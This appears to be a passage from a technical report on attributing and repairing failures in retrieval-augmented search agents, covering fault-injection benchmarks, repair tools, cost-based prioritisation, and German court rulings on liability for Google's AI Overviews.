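A majority vote helps only if the readers make different mistakes. If three readers are each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 78 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they will always agree, but the majority will still be right only 70 percent of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that combining several automated readers doesn't by itself make the verdict reliable.

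The recorded reasons are most useful when the vote is split. Suppose two readers blame the shop's retriever for putting the sale terms 40th and a third blames the ranker for leaving them there. If the shop recorded only the majority vote, it would list a retriever fault. From the reasons, it can see that all three readers agree on what happened and differ only on how high the retriever should have placed the passage, which the shop can settle by writing a clearer specification.

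## Systems that search several times before answering

In the examples so far, the shop's assistant has searched once per question. Many assistants are now *search agents*, in which the generator reads the results, writes another query, and repeats this until it is ready to answer. If the generator writes a bad query along the way, the cause may be misleading results from an earlier search.

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a lamp from the shop's anniversary event. The assistant first has to find out what kind of event it was, then look up the terms. It was an ordinary sale, so she has 14 days. But the assistant's second query is "clearance return terms". The retriever finds exactly that page, and the assistant tells her that she can't return the lamp. Three different histories could lie behind that query:

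- The first search returned an undated page about last year's event, which was a clearance. The retriever is at fault.
- The first search returned the right page and the generator misread it. The generator is at fault.
- The first search returned nothing useful and the generator guessed that the event was a clearance. Both are at fault, the retriever first.

The second search looks the same in all three, so the engineer has to find where the word "clearance" first appears in the trace.

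Finding a bad query is only weak evidence of what caused a failure, because bad queries are common. *QREF* (2026) examined 1,992 batches of queries from one search agent and found a flaw in 47 percent of them. At least one batch was ineffective in 86 percent of complete runs.

A missing document is also weaker evidence against the retriever when a system searches several times than when it searches once. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave six agents the same retriever and the same 830 questions. For five of the agents, 51.6 to 64.1 percent of failures were runs that never found a gold document. But the average share of gold documents found ranged from 52.0 to 78.7 percent across the agents, and only the way they searched can explain that difference. The agent that found the fewest gold documents made the most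 searches, so the difference didn't come from some agents searching more.

Repeated searching also adds stages that can fail. Aghajani Asl and colleagues sorted 200 errors from a system that checks after each round of searching whether it has enough evidence. They attributed 32.5 percent to retrieval, 31.0 percent to generation and 24.5 percent to that check, which sometimes stopped the search too early. Most of the rest came from splitting up the question badly. The main cause of the retrieval failures was that the collection lacked the information, so the retriever could not have found it.

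Some labelling rules determine in advance which components can be blamed. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs and had annotators mark the critical error in each. When the problem first appeared in the search results, annotators blamed the query if it was wrong, and otherwise the first decision that misused the results. Under this rule, annotators could not blame the retriever, even if it missed the right page for a good query.

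### Planting a fault at a known step

Expert labels can be disputed, so some researchers test diagnosers by *fault injection*, planting a fault themselves so that they know where it is. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs built this way. Its builders planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, apply the idea to search agents with a benchmark called AgenticRAG-FP:

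1. Record the agent's run on a question that needs several searches.
2. Choose one search step and spoil its query or its results.
3. Let the same agent carry on from there, writing new queries and a new answer.
4. If the answer is wrong, have each diagnoser name the step with the planted fault.

They tested four diagnosers. The *coverage rule* checks how many words of the right final answer appear in each step's passages, and blames the first step that falls below a threshold. An LLM judge reads the trace and names the earliest step that went wrong. The other two diagnosers repair one step at a time, starting with the first, and blame the first step whose repair corrects the answer. Both make the repair by running that step's original query again on the unspoiled documents, but they treat the later steps differently:

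- *Frozen repair* keeps the results of all the other searches as they were and asks for a new answer.
- *Regenerated repair* keeps only what came before the repaired step and lets the agent redo everything after it.

The first test used faults that are fairly easy to see, such as empty results, off-topic documents or an added false claim. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, had answered all the questions correctly before the tampering. The table shows the share of failures for which each diagnoser named the right step. It leaves out regenerated repair, which was not part of this test.

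| Diagnoser | Fault at step 1 (43 failures) | Fault at step 2 (36 failures) | Fault at step 3 (21 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLM judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Frozen repair | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Always answering "step 1" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The coverage rule named step 1 in 96 of the 100 failures, so its 0.91 is not evidence of skill. The final answer to a question like this usually turns up only in the last search, and the rule blames the first search for lacking it even when nothing has gone wrong there.

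The other two diagnosers did little better overall. Across the 100 failures, frozen repair found 41 of the planted faults and the judge found 29. A diagnoser that always answered "step 1" would have found 43.

On other benchmarks, always blaming the last step also scores well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that this fixed answer was right 88 percent of the time on one set of runs and 96 percent on another. An operator testing a diagnoser should first measure how well a fixed answer does on the same traces.

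### Freezing the later searches or redoing them

In the second, harder test, Pothuru and colleagues changed a single fact in otherwise relevant passages, so the search results still looked fine. They ran GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on two sets of questions and pooled the results.

| Diagnoser | Fault at step 1 (91 failures) | Fault at step 2 (51 failures) | Fault at step 3 (35 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
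| Coverage rule | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLM judge | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Frozen repair | 0.88 | 0.59 | Not tested |
| Regenerated repair | 0.92 | 0.14 | Not tested |

At step 2, frozen repair found 30 of the 51 faults and the judge found 25. Only frozen repair was right in 11 cases and only the judge in six, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Regenerated repair found only seven faults, although it did well at step 1.

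The lamp example suggests why. Suppose the first search correctly shows that the event was a sale, but the second returns an altered copy of the sale terms that gives 30 days. Regenerated repair starts at step 1 by repeating the first search, then lets the assistant search for the terms again. The new search finds the unaltered page and the assistant answers 14 days, so step 1 is blamed for a fault at step 2. Frozen repair handles this case correctly because it keeps the altered terms in place when it repeats the first search, so the answer doesn't change.

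When the fault is at step 1, freezing can be the worse choice. If the first search returned last year's page, frozen repair supplies the right page but keeps the clearance terms that the second search found. The assistant still has no passage with the 14 days, so step 1 appears not to be at fault. Regenerated repair lets the assistant write a new second query, and it then answers correctly.

Pothuru and colleagues describe this trade-off but don't consider it proven. Trying step 1 first also flatters both repairs when the fault is there.

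Shah points out that rerunning from an early, harmless step also reruns the faulty step after it, so the early step appears to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which a rerun still makes a clear difference. In the case of the altered terms, rerunning from either search would correct the answer, but rewriting only the final answer would not, so Shah would blame the second search. This method requires several reruns from every step.

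Pothuru and colleagues give a worked example from the harder test. The agent had to name the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. In the original run, the first search led to Indonesia, the second to East Timor and the third to its president, Francisco Guterres. The researchers then replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second search's results. The agent continued and finally reported that the sources didn't include the president's name.

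| Diagnoser | Step it blamed |
|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 1 |
| LLM judge | 3 |
| Frozen repair | 2 (correct) |
| Regenerated repair | 1 |

Planted faults can also be artificial. The one in this example puts a person's name in place of a country, which is much easier to notice than the plausible wrong country that a real retrieval error would more likely produce.

### Faults that never reach the answer

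The agent often recovers from a planted fault because a later search retrieves the correct information. The next table covers every run with an altered fact, including those in which the agent recovered.

| Step with the altered fact | Runs | Right answer | Answer repeated the altered fact | Wrong in some other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 168 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
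| 3 | 48 | 27% | 17% | 56% |

An agent has fewer chances to recover from a late fault, which may explain part of the drop at step 3. Position is probably not the whole explanation, because in the test with more visible faults, the agent recovered from 82–84% of them at every step. The 48 runs also all came from MuSiQue, the harder of the two question sets.

These rates are likely too high for a shop with an outdated page. Pothuru and colleagues altered only the copy of the passage that the agent had just read and left the document collection clean, so another search could find the correct version. If the page itself is wrong, every search will return the same error.

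The altered fact appeared in a later query in only 6 percent of runs with at least one later search. An engineer who checks the later queries for a false name will therefore usually find nothing, even when an earlier search caused the error.

The attribution scores come from small samples, and the failures at each step come from largely different questions, so the scores don't show how accuracy changes with depth. All four diagnosers also received the right answer, which isn't available when a real customer complains. In the harder test, each repair method could try only two steps and always began with the first. Scores for step 3 are missing because of this two-step limit, not because the methods failed to find the fault.

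Another weakness is that nobody reran the agent without a fault. Agents vary from run to run, so some of these runs might have gone wrong anyway, and some repairs may have worked only because the agent got a second try.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include such a control in a simulated retailer's back office. They restore the exact state before the step that a diagnoser blames, carry out its proposed correction and let the agent finish the task five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action and subtract the second success rate from the first:

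causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

The top score among 13 models was 51.3 points on 62 failures. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent seldom recovered from by itself, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out runs where luck plays a larger part. Any correction that works raises the score, whether or not it addresses the earliest fault.

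### Doctor-RAG

*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the faulty step and then repairs the run from that point. Pothuru and colleagues adapted their coverage rule from Doctor-RAG and gave it the same name, but the published system works quite differently, so the rule's scores of zero are not evidence against that system.

Doctor-RAG's diagnoser is a small language model trained for the task. It works through four checks:

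1. If the answer means the same as the right one but has different wording, the run has a *format error*.
2. If the searches found enough evidence, it has a *reasoning error*, and the faulty step is the first one where the reasoning departs from that evidence.
3. If evidence is missing, the diagnoser looks at each query. A query is valid if its names and facts come from the question or from earlier results, and if it asks for something specific and relevant. If a valid query failed to bring back what it asked for, the run has a *retriever error*.
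4. Otherwise it has a *search error*, and the faulty step is the first query that rests on an invented fact or a wrong assumption.

The third check generalizes the search for the word "clearance" in the lamp example. If the first search returned last year's page or nothing useful, a valid query failed, so the retriever gets the blame. If the generator misread the right page, the first query succeeded and the second was based on a mistake, so the run has a search error. The rule is biased towards blaming the retriever, because one failed valid query is enough, even if several invented queries did more harm.

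The repair keeps the steps before the fault and discards the reasoning after it. What it does next depends on the type of error.

| Error type | Repair | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Rewrite the answer | 39.5% |
| Reasoning | Reason again from the faulty step, using all the passages already found | 24.1% |
| Retriever | Reword each failed query in at least three ways and search again | 17.1% |
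| Search | Make a new plan and run new searches from the faulty step | 13.1% |

In one run, the agent had to decide which of two places in China is further south. It found passages showing that one was in the south of Liaoning province and the other in the northeast, but it chose the northeastern one. Doctor-RAG corrected the reasoning without searching again.

With Qwen3-8B as the language model and a standard search agent, Doctor-RAG repaired 21.8 percent of failed runs, compared with 12.2 percent for starting again from scratch and 13.9 percent for RAG-Critic, an earlier system that makes a new plan after each failure. Doctor-RAG also saved time by keeping the earlier steps. On one set of questions, it spent 308 seconds on diagnosis and repair across all the failures, compared with 713 seconds for starting again.

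Knowing the type of error seems to matter more than knowing the step where it occurred. On MuSiQue, Doctor-RAG raised the share of exactly correct answers by 11.4 points. The gain fell to 8.6 points when the repair always began at the start of the run, and to 6.3 when every error got the same generic repair.

Some of the advantage comes from generous scoring. For a format error, the repair produces at least ten versions of the answer and counts as a success if any matches the reference. Format errors made up about 12 percent of the failures but, going by the rates in the table, roughly a quarter of the successful repairs. The diagnoser's prompt also includes the right answer, so the shop could use the diagnoser on a test set but not on a customer's new question.

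The diagnoser learned from labels written by a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, and matched that model's labels on 81.3 percent of 3,131 failures. It matched them on 89.1 percent of retriever errors but only 62.0 percent of search errors. Of the 587 mismatches, 364 were between those two types, so the diagnoser was least reliable at telling whether the query or the retriever was to blame.

This confusion did little harm to repair. When Jiao and colleagues repaired the 587 disputed cases according to the larger model's labels, the success rate rose only from 17.2 to 19.8 percent. Both kinds of error lead to new queries and another search, which can find the missing page whichever stage caused the error. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that Doctor-RAG identified the right stage.

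## From a verdict to a repair

An engineer can work on only one or two repairs at a time, and the rule she uses to assign blame affects which one she starts with. In the invented 1,000-question pipeline, she would start with the retriever if she used the earliest-fault rule, but with the generator if she compared the gains from perfecting one stage at a time. Neither method accounts for which improvements she could buy or how long they would take to install.

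### Gain, cost and damage

A better basis for her plan is the gain she can expect from an improvement that is actually available, divided by its cost:

priority = (answers corrected − answers broken) / cost

Suppose the shop can buy products that halve each stage's failure rate. It could also give the generator clearer instructions, which would lower its failure rate from 20 to 18 percent. The costs below are invented too.

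| Repair | Expected gain in answers | Days of work | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New retriever | 56 | 14 | 4 |
| New ranker | 56 | 4 | 14 |
| New generator | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| Clearer instructions | 13 | 1 | 13 |

This method puts the ranker first, although neither of the others does. Changing the retriever takes a lot of work because a new embedding model gives every passage a different vector, so the shop has to rebuild its whole index.

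The engineer should recalculate after each repair. With the new ranker in place, more gold passages reach the generator, so the gain from a new generator rises from 64 to 72. She should also include running costs, since a stronger generator may cost more per question. If no better product exists yet, people can do its job, as in Nushi and colleagues' captioning experiment.

A developer who reruns only the failures can easily overlook answers that a change has broken. *RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) describes a tool that groups similar failures and proposes one change for each group. The developer approves or rejects the change and can then test it. On a small benchmark about fictional companies, adding a ranker improved all seven of the answers it was meant to fix. Raising the number of retrieved passages from three to six improved five of eight answers, left two unchanged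 and made one worse.

These tests covered only the affected questions, so they couldn't reveal damage to answers that were already right. Adding passages to the prompt, as in Muthyam's experiment, risks such damage.

A safer check is to rerun the whole test set and count both the answers the repair corrects and the ones it breaks. Suppose the clearer instructions correct 40 answers and break 27, for a net gain of 13. Even if the instructions had no real effect, chance would produce a split this uneven more than one time in ten, so the engineer shouldn't rely on the gain. She should also rerun the unchanged system, since some answers will change without any repair.

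### Repairing the system that RAGEC diagnosed

Leung and colleagues used RAGEC's counts to choose repairs for their own test system, then ran it again on the same questions. They made two kinds of change:

- They had been cutting documents into passages of 128 tokens. They switched to splitting at sentence boundaries, with passages of about the same size, so that fewer splits would separate a fact from its context.
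- They increased the number of passages the retriever returned and the number the ranker passed on.

Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.3 to 82.8 percent. That share appears to include refusals, because it matches the share of answers not marked wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from wrong answers that became "I don't know".

| Stage RAGEC blamed | Errors before | Share before | Errors after | Share after |
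|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 28.7% | 88 | 16.5% |
| Retrieval | 262 | 31.5% | 130 | 24.3% |
| Ranking | 59 | 7.1% | 28 | 5.2% |
| Generation | 272 | 32.7% | 288 | 53.9% |
| Total | 832 | 100% | 534 | 100% |

The generator's errors rose by just 16, from 8.8 to 9.3 percent of all questions, so the shares alone exaggerate how much worse it became. Its share would have risen to 52.5 percent even if its error count had stayed at 272, because the errors blamed on the other stages fell by more than half.

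A higher count doesn't show that the generator got worse either. In the invented pipeline, halving the retriever's misses raises the generator's errors from 128 to 144 and the ranker's from 144 to 162. Both work as before, but they receive more gold passages and so have more chances to fail.

RAGEC's more-than-half threshold may also have shifted the blame for some errors, because passing on more passages can move it from the search to the generator without changing the answer.

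The mix of generator errors changed more than the total. Cases of fabricated content rose from 34 to 53 and mistakes in the order of events from 3 to 13, while misinterpretations fell from 178 to 164. The extra passages may have given the generator more material to mix up. But RAGEC doesn't classify error types reliably, so the rise in fabrication is mainly a reason to read those 53 answers.

The experiment also can't show how much each change helped. The new splitting and the longer lists could each have reduced both the chunking errors, which fell by 151, and the retrieval and ranking errors, which fell by 163. In the typhoon example, better splitting might have kept the country's name with the fact, but a longer list might have included the passage anyway.

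Leung and colleagues would have needed two more runs to separate the effects, one with only the new splitting and one with only the longer lists. Making both changes at once was reasonable if they only wanted fewer errors. But longer prompts cost more for every question, and an operator who copied both changes wouldn't know whether she needed the longer lists.

### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

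An engineer can use a repair to test the verdict that prompted it. If the ranker caused the 144 errors blamed on it, a better ranker should correct many of those and few of the 180 blamed on the retriever. If it mostly corrects errors not blamed on the ranker, she should doubt the verdicts, even if the total number of errors has fallen.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, built a debugging tool for teams of agents around this idea. It works in four steps:

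1. A language model divides a failed run into separate attempts, each beginning with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected mistake.
3. It writes a correction, which is either a revised plan or a clearer instruction to one of the agents.
4. The system returns to the saved state just before the mistake and continues from there with the correction. It does this three times.

The tool counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the correction, the diagnosis is partly validated if they got noticeably further through the task and refuted if they didn't. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive because the agents never carried out the correction.

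The table shows the results for Magentic-One, the team of agents described earlier. AssistantBench and GAIA are collections of tasks that mostly require finding information online.

| Tasks | Diagnoses tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
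| Total | 234 | 49 | 16 | 46 | 123 |

The tool refuted almost as many diagnoses as it fully validated. In one refuted case, the language model's diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The correction was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again. Without the test, an engineer might have spent days improving the agent's file search.

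Inconclusive results can also lead to repairs. In one case, the correction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files. The system could then solve three tasks whose earlier tests had been inconclusive.

Corrected runs succeeded 17.6 percent of the time on the first two sets of tasks and 27.5 percent on the easiest set. A different team of agents, working on mathematics problems, succeeded in 49.0 percent of corrected runs.

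Some of those successes may be luck. If a failed run would succeed 40 percent of the time when repeated unchanged, a useless correction would pass the two-out-of-three test 35 percent of the time. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, avoid this by subtracting the success rate with the original action from the rate with the corrected one, as Canale and Soulis do.

A correction can also work without addressing the original fault. Ma and colleagues found that several corrections could each fix the same failed run. Pothuru and colleagues point out that correcting a later step can restore the answer even when that step went wrong only because of an earlier one. Jiao and colleagues found that Doctor-RAG's repairs often worked whichever of two stages it diagnosed as faulty. A successful repair therefore supports a diagnosis most strongly when repairs aimed at other stages fail.

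Other tools don't always run the corrected system. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that replaces one step of a failed run at a time, and reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failures. The tool ran the corrected steps only for coding tasks, which account for 201 of these repairs. For the other tasks, it predicted whether the correction would work. Its repair rate was lowest, at 21.9 percent, on difficult web questions, where many runs had failed to find the evidence and rewriting one step couldn't supply it.

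A model can sometimes repair a failure without finding the faulty step. On the coding tasks, having the model criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3 percent of failures, compared with 41.2 percent for CausalFlow. But on medical questions that required browsing, the same approach lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about what caused a failure need reruns and evidence that each rerun starts from the same state as the original. They restored 24 saved states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. The copies appeared identical, but 9 of the 24 behaved differently from the original run when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random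 number sequence that determined when a tool failed, and restoring that position removed every difference.

The final scores were the same either way, and the test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it's unclear how much such differences matter in practice. A simple precaution is to restore the state and rerun the original action alongside the correction.

The best correction also depends on the model that carries it out. Liao and Liang collected failed runs of a 7-billion-parameter model in a simulated household and tried many single-step corrections. When they chose corrections by how well they worked for a 14-billion-parameter model, the smaller model's success probability was 0.25 lower than when they chose by its own reruns. Twenty reruns of the larger model per correction were no more useful for choosing than two reruns of the smaller model.

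A later version of the same model was an even worse guide. It had one more round of training, and using its reruns to choose corrections for the earlier version led to losses of 0.55 to 0.60. The losses were much smaller in other settings, including 0.07 in a simulated online store, where the score was a reward from 0 to 1. The shop should still test new instructions on the generator its customers use, and again when the supplier updates it.

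### Easy repairs and stages with scores

Engineers often choose whichever repair they can try quickly. Romero Lauro, Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Without the Lag*, interviewed six people who built systems with retrieval. None had changed the length or overlap of the indexed passages during development, because each change meant rebuilding the index, which can take hours.

The researchers then built a tool that prepares several indexes in advance, and asked 12 other engineers to use it to improve a hospital's question-answering system. The engineers changed passage length more often than any other search setting. On average, 71.3 percent of each engineer's changes would have required a new index in an ordinary system. The starting passages were short, which may have encouraged these changes, but many systems probably keep a poor passage length just because nobody wants to wait for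 a new index.

The generator's instructions take seconds to edit. The engineers in the study quickly looked at what each edit did, but none measured the effect. This favours edits that fix the answer the engineer is looking at. The shop could add "Sale items: 14 days" to the generator's instructions, which would probably correct the customer's answer whether the retriever missed the sale terms or the ranker cut them. But the search could fail in the same way if the next customer asks about gift cards.

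Engineers may also favour stages that are easy to score. A team with gold passages can calculate recall automatically, whereas judging a full answer takes a person or another model. In the hospital study, 11 of the 12 engineers checked the retrieved passages first, even when the output suggested that the language model had reasoned badly. Starting there is sensible because new instructions can't reliably make up for a missing passage. But a team that tracks only recall could report progress while the answers get worse. The ranker may also get little attention if the trace has no field for it.

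Engineers who agree on which stage failed may still disagree on how to repair it. When the search returned the wrong passages, all 12 engineers tried longer passages, though one rewrote the query first. Three also tried retrieving fewer passages, and one tried retrieving more. Romero Lauro and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the field has no established best practice, so engineers who blame the retriever still have several repairs to compare.

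### Faults between components

Safety engineers have long objected that looking for a single root cause draws attention to one component and away from how the components fit together. In the shop, the retriever might return pages on the right topic, the ranker might put the closest match first, and the generator might follow its instruction to answer from the best passage available. Each stage does what the shop specified, but the customer still gets the wrong answer because nobody decided what should happen when no passage covers sale items.

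Evidence from agents that use outside tools supports the objection. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures, 56 of which people attributed to the path between the language model and the tool. An LLM judge that read each trace blamed the language model for 97 of the 102. Rerunning individual steps often doesn't help, because the fault may change a request on its way to the tool, and that change isn't recorded as a step. Similarly, an engineer who considers only the retriever, ranker and generator can miss a fault in the code that packs passages into the prompt.

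Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they re-examined 29 runs from the Who&When benchmark. They considered the expert label uncertain in 14 runs, and in five of these the difficulty was how the agents worked together. In one run, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Blaming either agent misses a possible design repair, which is to require agents to report instructions they can't follow.

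Learned components make such faults more likely. Wu and colleagues note that engineers can usually change a well-designed part of ordinary software without disrupting the rest, because its specification states what it must do. Machine-learning models rarely have such a specification, so other components can come to depend on their particular mistakes.

Some researchers therefore want diagnoses to name more than one cause. In and colleagues argue that a failure can have several valid explanations. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on teams of agents, recommends identifying a set of responsible points and how much each contributed. Redesigning the whole system can also help. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an earlier study of agent teams in which two design changes brought gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percent.

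The objection is a good reason to consider more places for a repair, but someone still has to choose a particular file, setting or product to change, because the budget won't cover every possible cause. The connections between components can be repaired too. The engineer can add the packing code and the rule for missing passages to her list and estimate their gains and costs just as she does for the retriever.

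The best place for a repair may also be outside the faulty stage. The shop could add a sentence to its general returns page saying that sale items have a 14-day limit. This would take a few minutes, and because the search already finds that page, it would probably correct the customer's answer whether the retriever missed the right page or the ranker cut it. It wouldn't help with other pages that the retriever misses or the ranker cuts, so the engineer should keep those faults on her list.

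## Who is held responsible

An engineer who only wants better answers can repair whichever part is easiest to change. Compensation is harder because someone has to link the faulty stage to a company or person, and stages don't always correspond to companies or people. A customer who lost money because of a wrong answer wants compensation, and a shop that pays her may want to recover the money from a supplier.

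### From stages to parties

Suppose the shop buys its retriever, ranker and generator from three suppliers, connects them with its own code and puts its own name on the assistant.

| Party | Who it is here | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the documents | The shop | Whether the sale terms are correct and dated |
| Search supplier | The company behind the embedding model | Which passages count as similar to the question |
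| Ranking supplier | The company behind the ranker | The order of the candidates |
| Model provider | The company behind the language model | How the generator reads its prompt |
| Deployer | The shop again | The choice of products, the instructions, the cutoffs and the packing code |
| User | The customer | What she asks, and whether she checks the answer |

The shop appears twice, and it also makes decisions inside stages that other companies supply. If the ranker puts the sale terms seventh and the shop has set it to pass on only six passages, the log shows a ranker fault. The ranker's supplier can reply that seventh out of 64 is a good result and that the shop chose the cutoff. The model provider can reply similarly if the generator followed the shop's instructions.

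The rule for assigning blame also changes who has to answer for the error.

| What the trace and reruns show | Earliest-fault rule | But-for test, one stage at a time |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever missed the sale terms, and the generator would have read them correctly | Search supplier | Search supplier |
| The retriever missed the sale terms, and the generator would have misread them | Search supplier | Nobody |
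| The ranker passed on the sale terms and the general page, and the generator followed the general page | Ranking supplier if its job includes leaving out such pages, otherwise model provider | Ranking supplier and model provider |
| The sale terms were out of date | No stage, which leaves the shop as publisher | No stage, which leaves the shop as publisher |

In the second case, the degree of responsibility would split the blame equally between the search supplier and the model provider.

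Over many errors, the choice of rule can substantially change how much each supplier owes. Suppose each of the 452 wrong answers in the invented pipeline costs the shop €10, and the shop's contracts make each supplier pay for the errors that the rule assigns to its product.

The search supplier would then owe €1,800 under the earliest-fault rule but only €1,120 under the but-for test. The but-for test would also leave the shop to bear €1,000 itself. The model provider would owe €1,280 under either rule, but €1,627 under the Shapley value. Each supplier has a reason to argue for a different rule, so the shop should set the rule in its contracts before a dispute arises.

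The contracts should also specify who measures performance. A search company can truthfully report high recall, and a model provider can truthfully report high accuracy with gold passages, while the shop's customers still get wrong answers because of the ranker or the packing code. A supplier's own test can be honest and useful, as with the embedding model whose makers disclosed their interest and released their data, but the supplier still chooses the questions and which competitors to compare against.

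### How Google explained its errors in 2024

In May 2024, Google released AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes from search results, to everyone in the United States. Within a couple of weeks, people were sharing Overviews with absurd advice, such as using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

Google responded in a public statement, *AI Overviews*, that the feature shows only information supported by top web results, and so generally doesn't "hallucinate" as other language-model products might. Google said errors usually happen because the feature misinterprets a query, misinterprets "a nuance of language on the web", or lacks good information to draw on.

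Two of the three reasons are misreadings by Google's own system, and only the third lies outside the pipeline, although together they seem to shift the blame to odd questions and bad web pages. Misunderstanding a query is a fault in the search or the generator, and misunderstanding a page is a fault in the generator.

The examples in Google's statement point more to outside causes. For the query "How many rocks should I eat?", Google said that practically nobody had asked this before and that few serious pages covered it. A geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject, and the Overview "faithfully linked" to that page.

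That answer was grounded, and the retriever couldn't have found a serious page because none existed. But a careful reader would have recognised the joke, so the generator is at fault under the careful-reader test. One could also blame the design, because the system couldn't adequately handle a question whose main source was satire.

Google reported more than a dozen technical improvements and described a few of them. Those it described limited satire and user-generated content, and stopped Overviews from appearing for some kinds of query. None was aimed at how the model reads a page. The best place for a repair may be outside the faulty stage, so these may be good repairs, but they are poor evidence about where the faults were.

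The only precise error figure in the statement is for content policy violations, which Google found on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview. Those violations involve harmful or obscene material, not wrong answers in general. Google wrote that Overviews were on par in accuracy with featured snippets, an older feature that shows an extract from a page, but gave no rate for either. It also published no traces, so outsiders couldn't check its diagnosis of any particular error.

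### An Overview that its sources didn't support

A German case from 2026 shows one error in detail. In January, someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview began with "yes" and described subscription traps, demands for payment from customers who had already paid, and frequent name changes to avoid recognition. It also linked the publisher to another company with a similar name.

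The publisher and a subsidiary asked for an injunction. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, found that none of the linked pages connected them with the other company. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about that company, didn't mention the publisher.

Google had said that this kind of error generally doesn't happen. A single case can't refute that, but *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found Overviews regularly include facts that go beyond the cited sources.

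The search probably supplied an article about the wrong company, and the generator then merged the two companies. A careful reader would have kept them apart, so at least part of the blame falls on the generator. This is an inference, because the judgment contains no trace of the system's run and the generator may have received more than the linked pages.

The court didn't need to know, because under the German rule it applied, someone who directly causes an unlawful disturbance must stop it whether or not they were at fault. The parties disputed whether the Overview was Google's own statement. Google compared itself to an ordinary search engine, which automatically displays what others have published and has to act only once somebody reports an obvious violation. It also pointed to real customer complaints about the publisher on review sites, and argued that users could follow the links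 and check.

The court rejected this for several reasons:

- The Overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.
- Google could have compared the Overview with its sources without contacting the websites, and hadn't done so even after the publisher complained.
- Readers had no particular reason to doubt a self-contained answer, and the chance to check a false statement elsewhere doesn't normally excuse whoever made it.
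- The publisher couldn't sue the websites for a claim that none of them had made.

The last reason is the strongest, because it applies to any system that combines documents. When a generator joins two accurate pages into a false claim, neither publisher has done anything wrong. If the operator could pass responsibility to its sources, the injured person would have nobody to sue.

The injunction covers most of the statements the publisher complained about, and Google must pay 80 percent of the court costs. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the theory of liability as unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary. In June, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google would appeal, so the ruling was not final.

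### A Berlin court takes the other view

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court reached a very different conclusion about the same kind of product. A perfume company had objected to AI summaries that answered questions about "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known brands. The summaries used the company's trademarks and linked to sellers of the imitations.

LG Berlin II (2026) dismissed the claim. In its view, users understand that the AI is summarising other people's pages, and the search company only provides the technical means. The content depends on which third-party information fits the query, and the company doesn't influence the choice of sources.

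That last point is hard to accept as a description of a pipeline, because a ranker exists to choose sources, and Google's own 2024 statement describes limiting satire and forum posts. But the court was only deciding whether the search company had used the trademark in its own commercial communication, which infringement requires. The perfume company had given no evidence that the search company favoured its advertisers' pages. The court's sentence about sources shouldn't be read as a finding about how retrieval works.

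Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, describes two markedly different views of the operator's role. The facts also differed. According to SKW Schwarz, another law firm, the Berlin summaries largely stayed within the ordinary search results. This report would therefore class them as mostly grounded, unlike the Munich answer.

Under the Munich court's reasoning, operators can be responsible for claims grounded in websites as well as for ungrounded ones. Some of the forbidden statements, such as the one about unanswered letters, may have come from customer reviews. The court held Google responsible for those too, because the Overview had reworded them and presented them as fact, and Google hadn't shown that they were true.

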